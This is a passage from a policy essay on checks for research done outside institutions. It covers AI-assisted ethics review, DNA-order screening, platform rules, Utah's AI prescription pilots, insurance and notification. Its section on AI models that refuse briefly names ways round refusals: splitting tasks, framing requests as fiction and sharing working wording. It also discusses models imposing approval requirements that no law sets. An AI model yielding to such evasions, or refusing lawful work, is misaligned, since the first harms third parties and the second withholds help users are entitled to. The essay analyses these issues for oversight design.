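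Software could make boards more consistent by giving them a searchable record of their decisions. Many boards have none, so two similar applicants may get different answers because nobody remembers the first case. However, Porsdam Mann and colleagues would also use the differences between the system's first answer and the board's final decision to train it further. This would train the system to agree with the board even where the board is wrong. If a board had never asked for an independent literature search, a system trained on its decisions might treat one as unnecessary.

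In an interview about Porsdam Mann and colleagues' proposal, one of its co-authors distinguishes simple uses, such as summarising an application, from more substantive ones, such as prompting a board to reconsider its decision. Even a summary can affect the outcome, because board members may never discuss a risk that it leaves out.

### Tests of AI in ethics review

Grohmann built a working prototype, EthicAlly, for researchers in the social sciences and humanities. A user enters a field, a country and a research proposal. After 30 to 60 seconds, the system returns a list of problems, suggested changes and a risk score from 1 to 5. It doesn't approve anything, and it won't assess clinical research.

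Grohmann tested EthicAlly on 25 fictional proposals, each with a deliberate ethical problem, and it found the intended problem in 24. In one of these, a surgeon who ran a ward wanted to interview its patients. The proposal promised that refusing would not affect their care, but EthicAlly still identified the pressure to agree and recommended an independent interviewer. It missed the problem in a scheme to encourage homeless people into work. Grohmann considered the scheme an attempt to make them conform, but many human reviewers might also have thought it harmless.

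Scoring 24 out of 25 is promising, but it is consistent with a true rate as low as about 80%. Another AI model wrote the proposals after being told which problem to include, and real applicants may describe their studies less clearly. Because every proposal contained a problem, the test didn't measure how often EthicAlly would object to a sound study.

In a narrower test, *Developing artificial intelligence tools for institutional review board pre-review*, Fukataki, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to extract facts from Japanese clinical research documents, ten times for each task. It was fully accurate every time on each study's design and on its risks and benefits, and 80% of the time on its aims and background. With a customised prompt, the model listed the same two benefits to participants in every run, but with a general prompt it listed between three and eight. A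 board that relied on the longer lists could overestimate what participants stood to gain. One person scored the answers, and the study did not compare them with a board's review.

*Evaluating Large Language Models for Quality Control in Research Ethics Review* used three AI systems to check participant information sheets from six British trials against national standards. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the most accurate and took about seven minutes per application. Two reviewers scored the results without knowing which system had produced them. According to *AI and the HRA*, the Health Research Authority has also tried AI on past applications and hoped to run a larger pilot in 2025. Its May 2026 plan covers AI-written protocols and training for committee members, but does not commit the authority to using AI in its own reviews.

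These tests used models from 2024 and 2025, so current models would probably do better. But no published test appears to have compared how many dangers an AI system and a real ethics board found in the same applications.

The nearest comparisons come from academic publishing. Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez (2026), in *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?*, had three leading models review 300 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference. All three distinguished accepted papers from rejected ones, but unlike the human reviewers, they did not distinguish papers chosen for talks from those chosen for posters. Two-thirds of the papers in that sample had been accepted, whereas *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) tested several methods at a realistic acceptance rate. Only one method matched the conference's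 actual decisions more often than rejecting every paper would have, and by just 0.3 percentage points. The paper warns against letting any of these methods accept or reject papers on its own.

Ethics review has the same difficulty in reverse, because boards refuse so few studies. Suppose 20 of 1,000 protocols are dangerous. A program that approved everything would be right 98% of the time but would catch none of the dangerous protocols. A tool that caught 90% of them and wrongly flagged 10% of the sound ones would be right only 90% of the time, but would catch 18 of the 20. It would also flag 98 sound protocols, so only about one warning in six would be correct. Such a tool could be very helpful to a board that investigates its warnings, but would wrongly refuse many sound protocols if it decided alone. The test with planted flaws described earlier would measure missed dangers and false warnings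 separately.

### Over-reliance and AI that judges its own work

Porsdam Mann and colleagues worry that board members will think less carefully about an application if an AI report leads them to believe the hard part is already done. Joel Seah, who co-wrote the proposal, adds in Kusterbeck (2025), *Ethical Controversy Over Researchers — and Soon, IRBs — Using AI Tools*, that many board members have no ethics training to help them question an AI system's ethical judgements, whereas doctors can often use their medical training to question its diagnoses.

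How much it matters if board members defer to review software depends on how accurate the software is. Suppose the board alone misses 30% of dangers and the software misses 10%. If their errors are independent, both miss only 3%. If the members accept the software's answer, they miss 10%, which is still better than working alone. But if the software misses 40%, a board that defers to it does worse than it would alone. Since nobody has measured these rates for ethics boards, a board can't yet know whether deferring would make its reviews better or worse.

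A board could reduce the danger by having members write down their main concerns before they see the AI report. It could also occasionally add a test protocol with a known flaw that the software misses, to check whether members still notice it. Both precautions would use up some of the time saved.

Applicants are also already using AI. The University of Queensland's *Guide for AI use in UQ Ethics Applications* (2026) lets researchers use AI to draft consent forms and think of ways participants' privacy could be breached. The University of Virginia's *Large Language Models for IRB Protocol Generation* describes a chatbot that the university's researchers are developing to help people write protocols. These tools could greatly reduce the time it takes to apply. Paul Conyngham spent about 180 hours on the ethics application for his dog's vaccine, much of it writing.

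But a well-written application can hide that nobody thought carefully about the study. Thomas Harter, who chairs an IRB in the American Midwest, told Kusterbeck that researchers rely on the board to catch ethical errors, while the board relies on the researcher to have designed a sound study. Harter's board now asks applicants whether they used AI to write the protocol.

If the same model writes and reviews an application, the same flaw can make both steps fail (a common-cause failure). For example, a model that has no information about the danger of inhaling a drug will leave that danger out of the protocol and then miss the omission in review. An applicant could also revise a plan until the screening tool no longer flagged it, which might improve the wording without making the study safer.

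Using a different company's model for the review would help, but both models may have learned from much of the same material. It would probably help more to give the reviewer information that did not come from the applicant, such as a new literature search, a pharmacist's opinion or reports from earlier studies. Disclosure alone would not remove the shared weakness, but the board would know where to look for it.

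Advarra's *New Paper Makes the Case for AI-Specific Guidance in Research Oversight* (2026) reports that research oversight specialists are calling for rules on using AI to prepare and review applications. They want people to remain responsible for the final decision. That would give research participants someone to hold to account, but it would protect them only if that person had the time and knowledge to disagree with the software.

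### Review for people without an institution

None of these improvements helps someone no board will accept. Independent boards already review studies for a fee, and they can be quick. Advarra advertises four to five business days from submission to full-board review of a new multi-site study, and one to two days for minimal-risk research. These are the company's own figures. They depend on a complete application, and answering the board's questions can add time.

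For someone with no funding, the fee is a bigger obstacle than the wait. A drug company can treat it as a small part of a trial's budget, but even $500 might be more than the marketing graduate spends on the rest of her survey. A board that depends on fees also has a reason to please applicants, who can go elsewhere. When GAO sent a fictitious device to three independent boards, one approved it. *Ethicists flirt with AI to review human research* (Zhao, 2025) reports a concern that commercial boards might use AI to put efficiency first.

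A public body could pay for reviews instead. The Ludwig Boltzmann Gesellschaft's committee is an example for Austrian social scientists, but high demand strained its resources, which is why Grohmann developed EthicAlly. A free service might have to reserve full reviews for studies that involve deception, vulnerable people or physical risk, and give other studies a short written opinion.

Citizen scientists could also set up their own boards. In New York, the Bronx Community Research Review Board has brought residents together to comment on research planned for their area. A similar board for patients who run their own studies would understand why they are willing to take risks, and might be easier to approach than a hospital committee. But its members might share the applicants' enthusiasm, and would need outside experts to identify the dangers of an unfamiliar drug. To stay independent,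 the board could include people with the disease who are not involved in the study and a doctor with no stake in it.

An advice service would be cheaper than a board. From 2015 to 2017, Columbia University offered researchers face-to-face help with ethics applications. *A personalized Institutional Review Board Liaison Service* (Abedin, Teller and colleagues, 2020) reports 501 consultations in 30 months, or about four a week. If each took an hour of staff time at $50, the service would have cost about $25,000, excluding office space and administration. Most questions concerned new protocols or the board's policies. The service shows that researchers will ask for help when it is easy to get, but these researchers worked at a university and needed approval anyway.

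Another precedent, from outside universities, is DIYbio.org, a network for amateur biologists, which in 2013 began to let hobbyists send safety questions to professional biosafety officers. Such a service can't refuse permission, but it can give an outside opinion and suggest a safer way to do a project. A tool such as EthicAlly could answer simple questions at any hour and pass difficult ones to a person. Its reports would need a clear statement that they are not ethics approvals, or users might show them to participants as proof that a board had checked the study.

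Advice and voluntary review would mainly help people who want to avoid hurting anyone but don't know how. The graduate might change an honest survey after a ten-minute conversation. But if she is determined to deceive people on a support forum, she has little reason to apply even for a free two-day review, because she can expect the board to object.

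## Placing checks with suppliers, platforms and AI developers

The marketing graduate can avoid an ethics board, but her covert experiment on problem drinkers still needs accounts on a support forum and an AI model that will write the messages. The forum could limit the accounts, and the model's developer could train it to refuse. These are supplier checks, in which whoever provides a material, service or platform that an activity needs decides whether to provide it, and they can stop people who would never ask for permission.

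Suppliers are imperfect gatekeepers because they usually lose money when they refuse a customer, and they often see only one part of a project. For example, a company that sequences DNA from saliva samples sent by post does not receive the study plan.

### Screening DNA orders

Biologists can order DNA from companies that make it to their design. Some sequences could help someone make a dangerous pathogen, so a supplier may screen both the order and the customer. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces the practice to 2002, when scientists made poliovirus by chemical synthesis. In the mid-2000s, private organisations developed screening software that gene synthesis companies could use voluntarily.

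On 5 November 2026 the White House made DNA screening a condition of federal research money. The rules take full effect in October 2027, according to *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security non-profit. Anyone with federal life sciences funding will then have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the benchtop machines that make them, from certified suppliers. To be certified, a supplier must send every order of at least 50 nucleotides, the building blocks of DNA, to a screener that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. It must also check who the customer is, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years.

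CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* explains that the previous framework, from 2024, relied mainly on suppliers' own word that they screened. NIST will now test the screeners, and HHS will publish a list of suppliers that comply. Benchtop synthesis machines must not run any job that a verified screener has not authorised, except for limited offline use. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and stay ineligible for up to five years. The violation can also count against the institution, which gives universities a reason to supervise purchases.

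Under this policy, someone can again refuse a request, keep a record of it and inform the authorities. It doesn't replace an ethics board's judgement of whether a project is worth its risks, because a screener looks only for DNA linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. The hobby biologist who wants to clear a lake of algae could probably order everything he needs, since the danger comes from releasing his bacterium into the drinking water.

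The policy also doesn't apply to him, because he has no federal grant. It leaves out privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals, including the people most likely to use AI in place of an institution. NTI points out that suppliers with both federally and privately funded customers may choose to screen everyone, but those with only privately funded customers have little reason to bear the cost.

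Congress could close this gap. NTI wants it to combine two bipartisan bills, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, into a law that makes every supplier screen its orders, whoever is buying. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter in June calling for mandatory screening, as did leaders of American companies that make synthetic DNA (FAI, *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping*, 2026). The DNA companies have a commercial reason to want a universal rule, since those that already screen compete with others that save money by not screening. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, attributes some of the proposals' momentum to industry support, but warns of regulatory capture, in which an industry gains too much influence over its regulator.

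A malicious buyer needs to find only one supplier that doesn't screen orders. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) describes targets for 2030 proposed by the biosecurity organisation Sentinel Bio. More than 80% of suppliers would screen orders and customers, and 90% would correctly identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If 80% of suppliers screened and each caught 90% of dangerous orders, a buyer who chose a supplier at random would face a 72% chance of detection, but one who knew which suppliers didn't screen could avoid detection entirely. Monrad and colleagues therefore want policies to leave malicious buyers unsure which suppliers would let an order through. This aim is in some tension with publishing a list of compliant suppliers.

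Reporting reduces the risk that someone refused by one checker will simply go to another. If one ethics board refuses a study, the researcher may be able to try another without anyone noticing. But a flagged DNA order goes to federal authorities such as the FBI, who may act before the buyer finds another supplier.

Kevin Esvelt of MIT welcomed the policy because it would make misuse harder, but expected it to create a lot of work for institutions' biosafety officers. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by *Science*, also reports two other specialists' reservations. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins noted that the rules apply only in the United States and only to newly sold machines. The government encourages manufacturers to buy back older machines but doesn't require it. Drew Endy of Stanford called verification real progress, but was unsure whether NIST would get the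 money for so much work in so little time. Hopkins is more hopeful about other countries, because foreign suppliers might adopt American standards to keep American customers.

### Laboratories that take remote orders

Some laboratories let customers design experiments online, then use robots or technicians to carry them out. A customer who has an AI agent design the experiment may need no laboratory skills. The laboratory is well placed to check the project because it sees the materials and the method. It could verify customers, ask what each experiment is for, and have a scientist read any request that involves animals or human samples. The scientist could refuse the work or suggest a safer version, and the laboratory would have a record of that response.

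The November policy covers purchases of synthetic DNA and synthesis machines, so it doesn't by itself require a laboratory to ask about an experiment's purpose. How much a laboratory asks often depends on its own rules. At the University of New South Wales, the director of the genomics centre had doubts about Paul Conyngham's request before agreeing to sequence his dog's DNA. A laboratory that processes thousands of orders automatically would have to pay someone to review them for such concerns, and its customers would face higher prices and longer waits. The check could still fail if the laboratory sees only one step of a larger project, or if customers move to a competitor that asks fewer questions.

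### Rules on forums and other platforms

A website can require researchers to ask permission before they experiment on its users. This gives the users a say through their moderators, who often know a forum far better than a university committee does. The requirement also covers researchers without an institution. But many moderators are volunteers with little time to read study plans. Someone who intends to deceive the users also has no reason to ask, and the University of Zurich's researchers did not ask before their experiment on Reddit.

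Limits on automated accounts don't depend on users being honest, but they can stop the wrong users. They hindered the AI Village agents' open recruitment for a harmless survey but didn't stop the Zurich team from posting under false identities for about four months.

Software that looks for hidden AI accounts also makes many mistakes when such accounts are rare. On a forum with a million accounts, 1,000 of them secretly run by AI, a detector might catch 90% of the AI accounts and wrongly flag 1% of the human ones. It would then flag 900 AI accounts and 9,990 people. Banning every flagged account would remove about eleven people for each AI account, and this could do more harm than the experiment on a support forum for drinkers.

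Laws can support these rules by requiring disclosure. California's bot law, as passed in 2018, forbids using an undisclosed bot to deceive someone into buying something or to influence their vote. The graduate is doing neither. Utah requires businesses to disclose generative AI in consumer transactions and in regulated occupations, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, but she isn't selling anything or practising a profession. A broader law could cover her, though someone would still have to notice that one person was using software to pose as forty former drinkers.

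Platform rules don't protect users from the platform itself. Facebook didn't need anyone else's permission to change what users saw in its 2012 experiment, so a platform's own research needs a reviewer outside the company.

### AI models that refuse, ask or refer

People often describe a project to an AI model before they have spent any money on it, while the plan is still easy to change. A developer can train the model to refuse a cruel request, suggest a safer version, ask whether an ethics board has approved the study, or direct the user to someone who will review it. Within minutes, the graduate's model could refuse to write shaming messages, propose an honest survey and name a board that accepts outside applicants.

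The model could also be too strict. Much American research by private individuals needs no approval, so a model that refused to help without it would impose a requirement that no legislature had passed. Asking users whether they have approval is less intrusive than refusing, but it works only if they answer truthfully. Boards could help by giving each approved study a code that software could check against their records. This check would also expose an invented board, like the one in the AI Village agent's unsent survey.

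Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026) describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave. It says that Claude typically can't verify who a user is or what they intend, and suggests that Claude imagine 1,000 people sending the same message. Claude should decline some tasks even if only one user in a million could use them to harm others. It can help with other tasks even if most users have bad intentions, because the possible harm is small or the benefit to everyone else is large. This approach resembles a regulator's decision about a whole class of applicants, and it means that Claude will sometimes refuse an honest person.

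The constitution treats risks to oneself more leniently. If someone wants to do something legal but very dangerous, Claude can express concern but should respect the decision. The retired bus driver with migraines might therefore get a warning about his research compound, while the lake biologist would find it harder to get help. The constitution compares Claude to a contractor who builds what clients want but "won't violate safety codes that protect others". It also warns against false refusals, saying that an unhelpful answer is never automatically safe.

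One passage in Anthropic's constitution for Claude addresses the worry that AI could replace the soldiers, officials and citizens whose cooperation people have needed to seize power. Anthropic wants Claude to think of itself as one of the "many hands" that such plans require, and to refuse to help even if Anthropic itself asks. Training Claude to refuse, as human helpers might have, is meant to preserve the restraint that Kulveit et al. and Fisher fear losing. But the passage is about coups, rigged elections and similar abuses. Most unapproved surveys and home experiments fall under the constitution's general advice on harm, which leaves more to Claude's judgement.

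A written instruction doesn't guarantee the behaviour. Anthropic accepts that Claude will sometimes make mistakes in grey areas, and warns that people may give false credentials or split a harmful task into innocent-looking parts. The graduate could ask for a few messages at a time and describe them as dialogue for a novel. Other companies' models may follow different rules, so she could also look for one that asks fewer questions.

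### One model with millions of users

When a project needed a statistician, a pharmacist and a lawyer, three people with different training had a chance to object. If one model does all three jobs, a danger it overlooks in one role will probably be overlooked in the others too. This is a common-cause failure, so three checks by the same model add much less protection than three independent checks would.

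A model can also repeat the same mistake across users. If 1,000 people each ask a different professional for help with the same harmful project, and each professional has a 5% chance of wrongly agreeing, about 50 people get help. If they all ask one model that has a 5% chance of misjudging that kind of project, either nearly everyone gets help or almost nobody does. The average number of people helped is the same, but in the bad case it is about twenty times as high. Real models' answers vary somewhat, but a user who finds wording that gets past a refusal can share it with everyone else.

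A single model also has advantages. The developer can correct a mistake for every user at once. If one successful attempt would do irreversible damage, a single judge is also safer than a thousand, any of whom could agree. But the second advantage disappears if people can switch to another model, especially one they can download and alter, because a request then only has to get past the most permissive model.

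Anthropic says that Claude isn't the only safeguard against misuse, so it doesn't need to be the last line of defence. That is reasonable when the user also has to get past a pharmacist or a DNA supplier. But someone running an online experiment from home may face no other check until a moderator notices the experiment.

Relying on models to refuse also gives their developers a lot of power. A developer can stop millions of people from using its model for a type of research, without passing a law or holding a hearing. An American ethics board that rejects a study must give written reasons and let the researcher respond, but a model can refuse without doing either. Like a university, a developer may also be cautious to protect itself. The constitution tells Claude to weigh legal and reputational harm to Anthropic, although it says Claude shouldn't otherwise favour the company's interests.

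The instruction that Claude should refuse even Anthropic is meant to limit this power, but Anthropic writes the constitution, trains the model and can change both. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, in the California Law Review, says the company takes the problem seriously and calls the treatment of conscientious objection the constitution's most striking feature. An article in Lawfare argues that a constitution normally limits a ruler's power in order to protect the ruled, and that Anthropic's doesn't set out to do this. Developers could publish their rules on refusals and let users appeal to someone outside the company. Governments could require this, but they would then gain influence over what people may ask a model to do.

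### Utah's AI prescriptions

A state can also decide which AI services may do a professional's work. Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can relax a state rule for one company if the agency in charge of the rule agrees. A pilot lasts up to 12 months, with up to two 12-month extensions. The office's first medical pilot was with Doctronic, a company whose chatbot renews existing prescriptions. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) reports that the pilot covers 192 drugs for chronic conditions. The state agreed not to enforce its unprofessional conduct laws against Doctronic as long as the company keeps to the contract.

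ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) describes a chatbot for renewing prescriptions. A patient confirms their identity online and answers questions about their medical history. The chatbot checks a national pharmacy database for a valid prescription, then either recommends a renewal or passes the patient to a doctor. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* gives the price as $4.

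In the first phase, a doctor reviews every renewal before it reaches the pharmacist. Once doctors have reviewed 250 renewals in a group of drugs, the state can let the AI send later ones in that group directly to the pharmacist, with doctors checking a random sample of about 10%. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, the original agreement required only 250 reviewed prescriptions in total. Counting each group separately is safer, because the AI's record with blood pressure tablets does little to predict how it will handle antidepressants. But 250 is still a small number, so even if none of those renewals contained a serious error, the true rate of serious errors could be as high as about 1.2%.

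TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* gives results for the first five months. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a doctor. Reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information first, such as a laboratory result, for the other 9%. At these rates, about 65 of every 1,000 requests would go straight to a pharmacy in the second phase when a doctor would have wanted more information. A 10% sample would catch six or seven of them, perhaps after the patient had taken the drug. The doctors also thought 31% of the cases the system passed on, or about 87 per 1,000 requests, did not need a doctor's attention.

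These figures are encouraging, but they are weak evidence. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* notes that the sample was small and that Doctronic's own doctors did the reviews, though the state has begun an independent review. The results also don't show how often two doctors would disagree about the same renewal, or whether any patient was harmed or helped.

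The pilot began without Utah's medical licensing board, which is usually one of the checks. Alan Smith, who heads the board, told ABC News that he and his colleagues learned of the pilot from the news. In April, 11 of the board's 14 members wrote to ask the state to suspend the pilot. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) is dated the next day. The state kept the pilot going, arguing that doctors were still reviewing every recommendation and that the AI could not start new prescriptions or change a treatment. The board has since set up a working group that comments on new proposals, and independent clinicians now review them too.

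In October, Utah added three more pilots. *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) lists them as first prescriptions for acne, prescription refills and care plans for pelvic floor therapy. According to Vaidya's *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health* (2026), all three could eventually work without human review. Nolla Health's acne service may diagnose only mild cases and prescribe only approved creams and similar skin treatments.

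Michelle Mello, a Stanford health policy scholar, had warned of "scope creep", in which a company changes an accepted AI system without the scrutiny it first received. Utah moved from renewals to first prescriptions in nine months, faster than many doctors would like, but it did so with a different company and a new agreement, not through an unreviewed change to an existing product.

The pilots keep several functions of an ordinary medical licence. The state can refuse a proposal or demand changes, companies report every month, and a pharmacist can refer any AI renewal to a doctor. Every prescription carries a licensed doctor's name, although in the second phase that doctor may never have read it. The pilots exclude controlled drugs.

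The federal position is less clear. ABC News reports that Doctronic's executives would not say whether they had sought permission from the FDA, which oversees AI that directly affects medical decisions. Lawmakers in Iowa, Idaho and elsewhere have introduced bills to license AI medical services. A licence would cover only services required to hold one, so it would not protect someone who asks a general chatbot for a dose and buys the compound online.

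### Identity and activity records for agents

Chan and colleagues propose identifiers and activity logs for agents. These could help a forum before anyone is hurt, as well as investigators afterwards. If every agent carried an identifier linked to its user, the forum could see that forty supposed strangers were agents of the same user, without learning the user's name. If someone was harmed, a court could order the company that issued the identifier to reveal the name.

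Records deter people who fear being traced and show the authorities which activities are becoming common, but they don't block or improve a plan as a review can. Anyone can run an unmarked agent on their own computer, so the system would work only if websites and suppliers turned unmarked agents away. That would burden people with good reasons to stay anonymous, such as an employee using an agent to expose a company's crimes. Logs kept for years would also contain private information that thieves or officials could misuse.

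### Compulsory insurance

Utah already requires companies in its medical pilots to have insurance against harm from AI, or show that they can pay for such harm, before they enrol a patient. Governments could also require individuals to buy insurance for risky projects. This would address Shavell's problem of people who can't pay for the harm they cause, and insurers would have a reason to ask for precautions because they would have to pay for the harm.

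An insurer that accepted the earlier estimate of the risk would charge the lake biologist at least $200,000, four times his savings, so insurance would work almost like a refusal. The insurer might charge much less if he first tested the bacterium in a closed pond.

Compulsory insurance would do little to stop the graduate. Almost none of the people she hurt would find out or sue, so an insurer would charge her a very low premium. Compulsory insurance also burdens careful people who can't afford the premium.

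### Notification in place of permission

Under a notification rule, people tell an authority what they plan to do but don't wait for approval. An amateur researcher might fill in a five-minute form with a contact address, the number of participants and the main risks. If the form went on a public register, participants could look up the study, and officials could warn everyone working on similar projects if someone discovered a danger.

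Notification is much cheaper than review. Reviewing the 10,000 amateur surveys in the earlier example would cost $5 million a year. If an office registered them all and reviewed one in fifty, the reviews would cost $100,000, plus the cost of running the register. The office could review the riskiest projects instead of a random sample, but it would depend on people describing the risks honestly.

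A notification rule can also include a short wait in which the authority may object, as with the FDA's 30-day wait for new drug trials. Such a wait, like the 60-day rule of the thalidomide era, depends on a busy reviewer remembering to reply. A notification gives no warning if nobody reads it, and people who plan to deceive their participants are unlikely to send one.

### How the options compare

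The options differ most in which people they miss. Combining them helps if each examines something different. For example, the lake biologist's DNA supplier might see nothing wrong with the order, while an insurer or an AI model checked the release itself.

| Option | Functions it restores | Who bears the cost | Whom it covers | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNA-order screening | Refusal, records, information for authorities | Suppliers, their customers, NIST | Federally funded buyers, fully from October 2027 | Private buyers, and dangers other than known pathogens and toxins |
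| Rules at remote laboratories | Refusal, revision, outside judgement, records | Laboratories and their customers | People who need the laboratory's equipment | Laboratories that ask few questions |
| Platform rules | Refusal, a say for users | Moderators, and people the site bans by mistake | Research on that platform | Well-disguised accounts, and the platform's own experiments |
| AI models that refuse, ask or refer | Refusal, revision, a route to outside judgement | Developers, and users with harmless requests | Everyone who uses that model | Other models, false answers, errors repeated across users |
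| Licences for AI services | Refusal, revision, outside judgement, records | The state and the company | Named companies doing specified tasks | General chatbots |
| Agent identity and records | Records, deterrence, information for authorities | Users, mainly through lost privacy | Agents with identifiers | Unmarked agents |
| Compulsory insurance | Outside judgement, and refusal through high prices | People who want to act | Harm that leads to claims | Harm that victims can't trace or that is too small to sue over |
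| Notification | Records, information for authorities, sometimes delay | Applicants, slightly, and the office that reads the forms | People willing to report their plans | Dishonest people, and notices that nobody reads |
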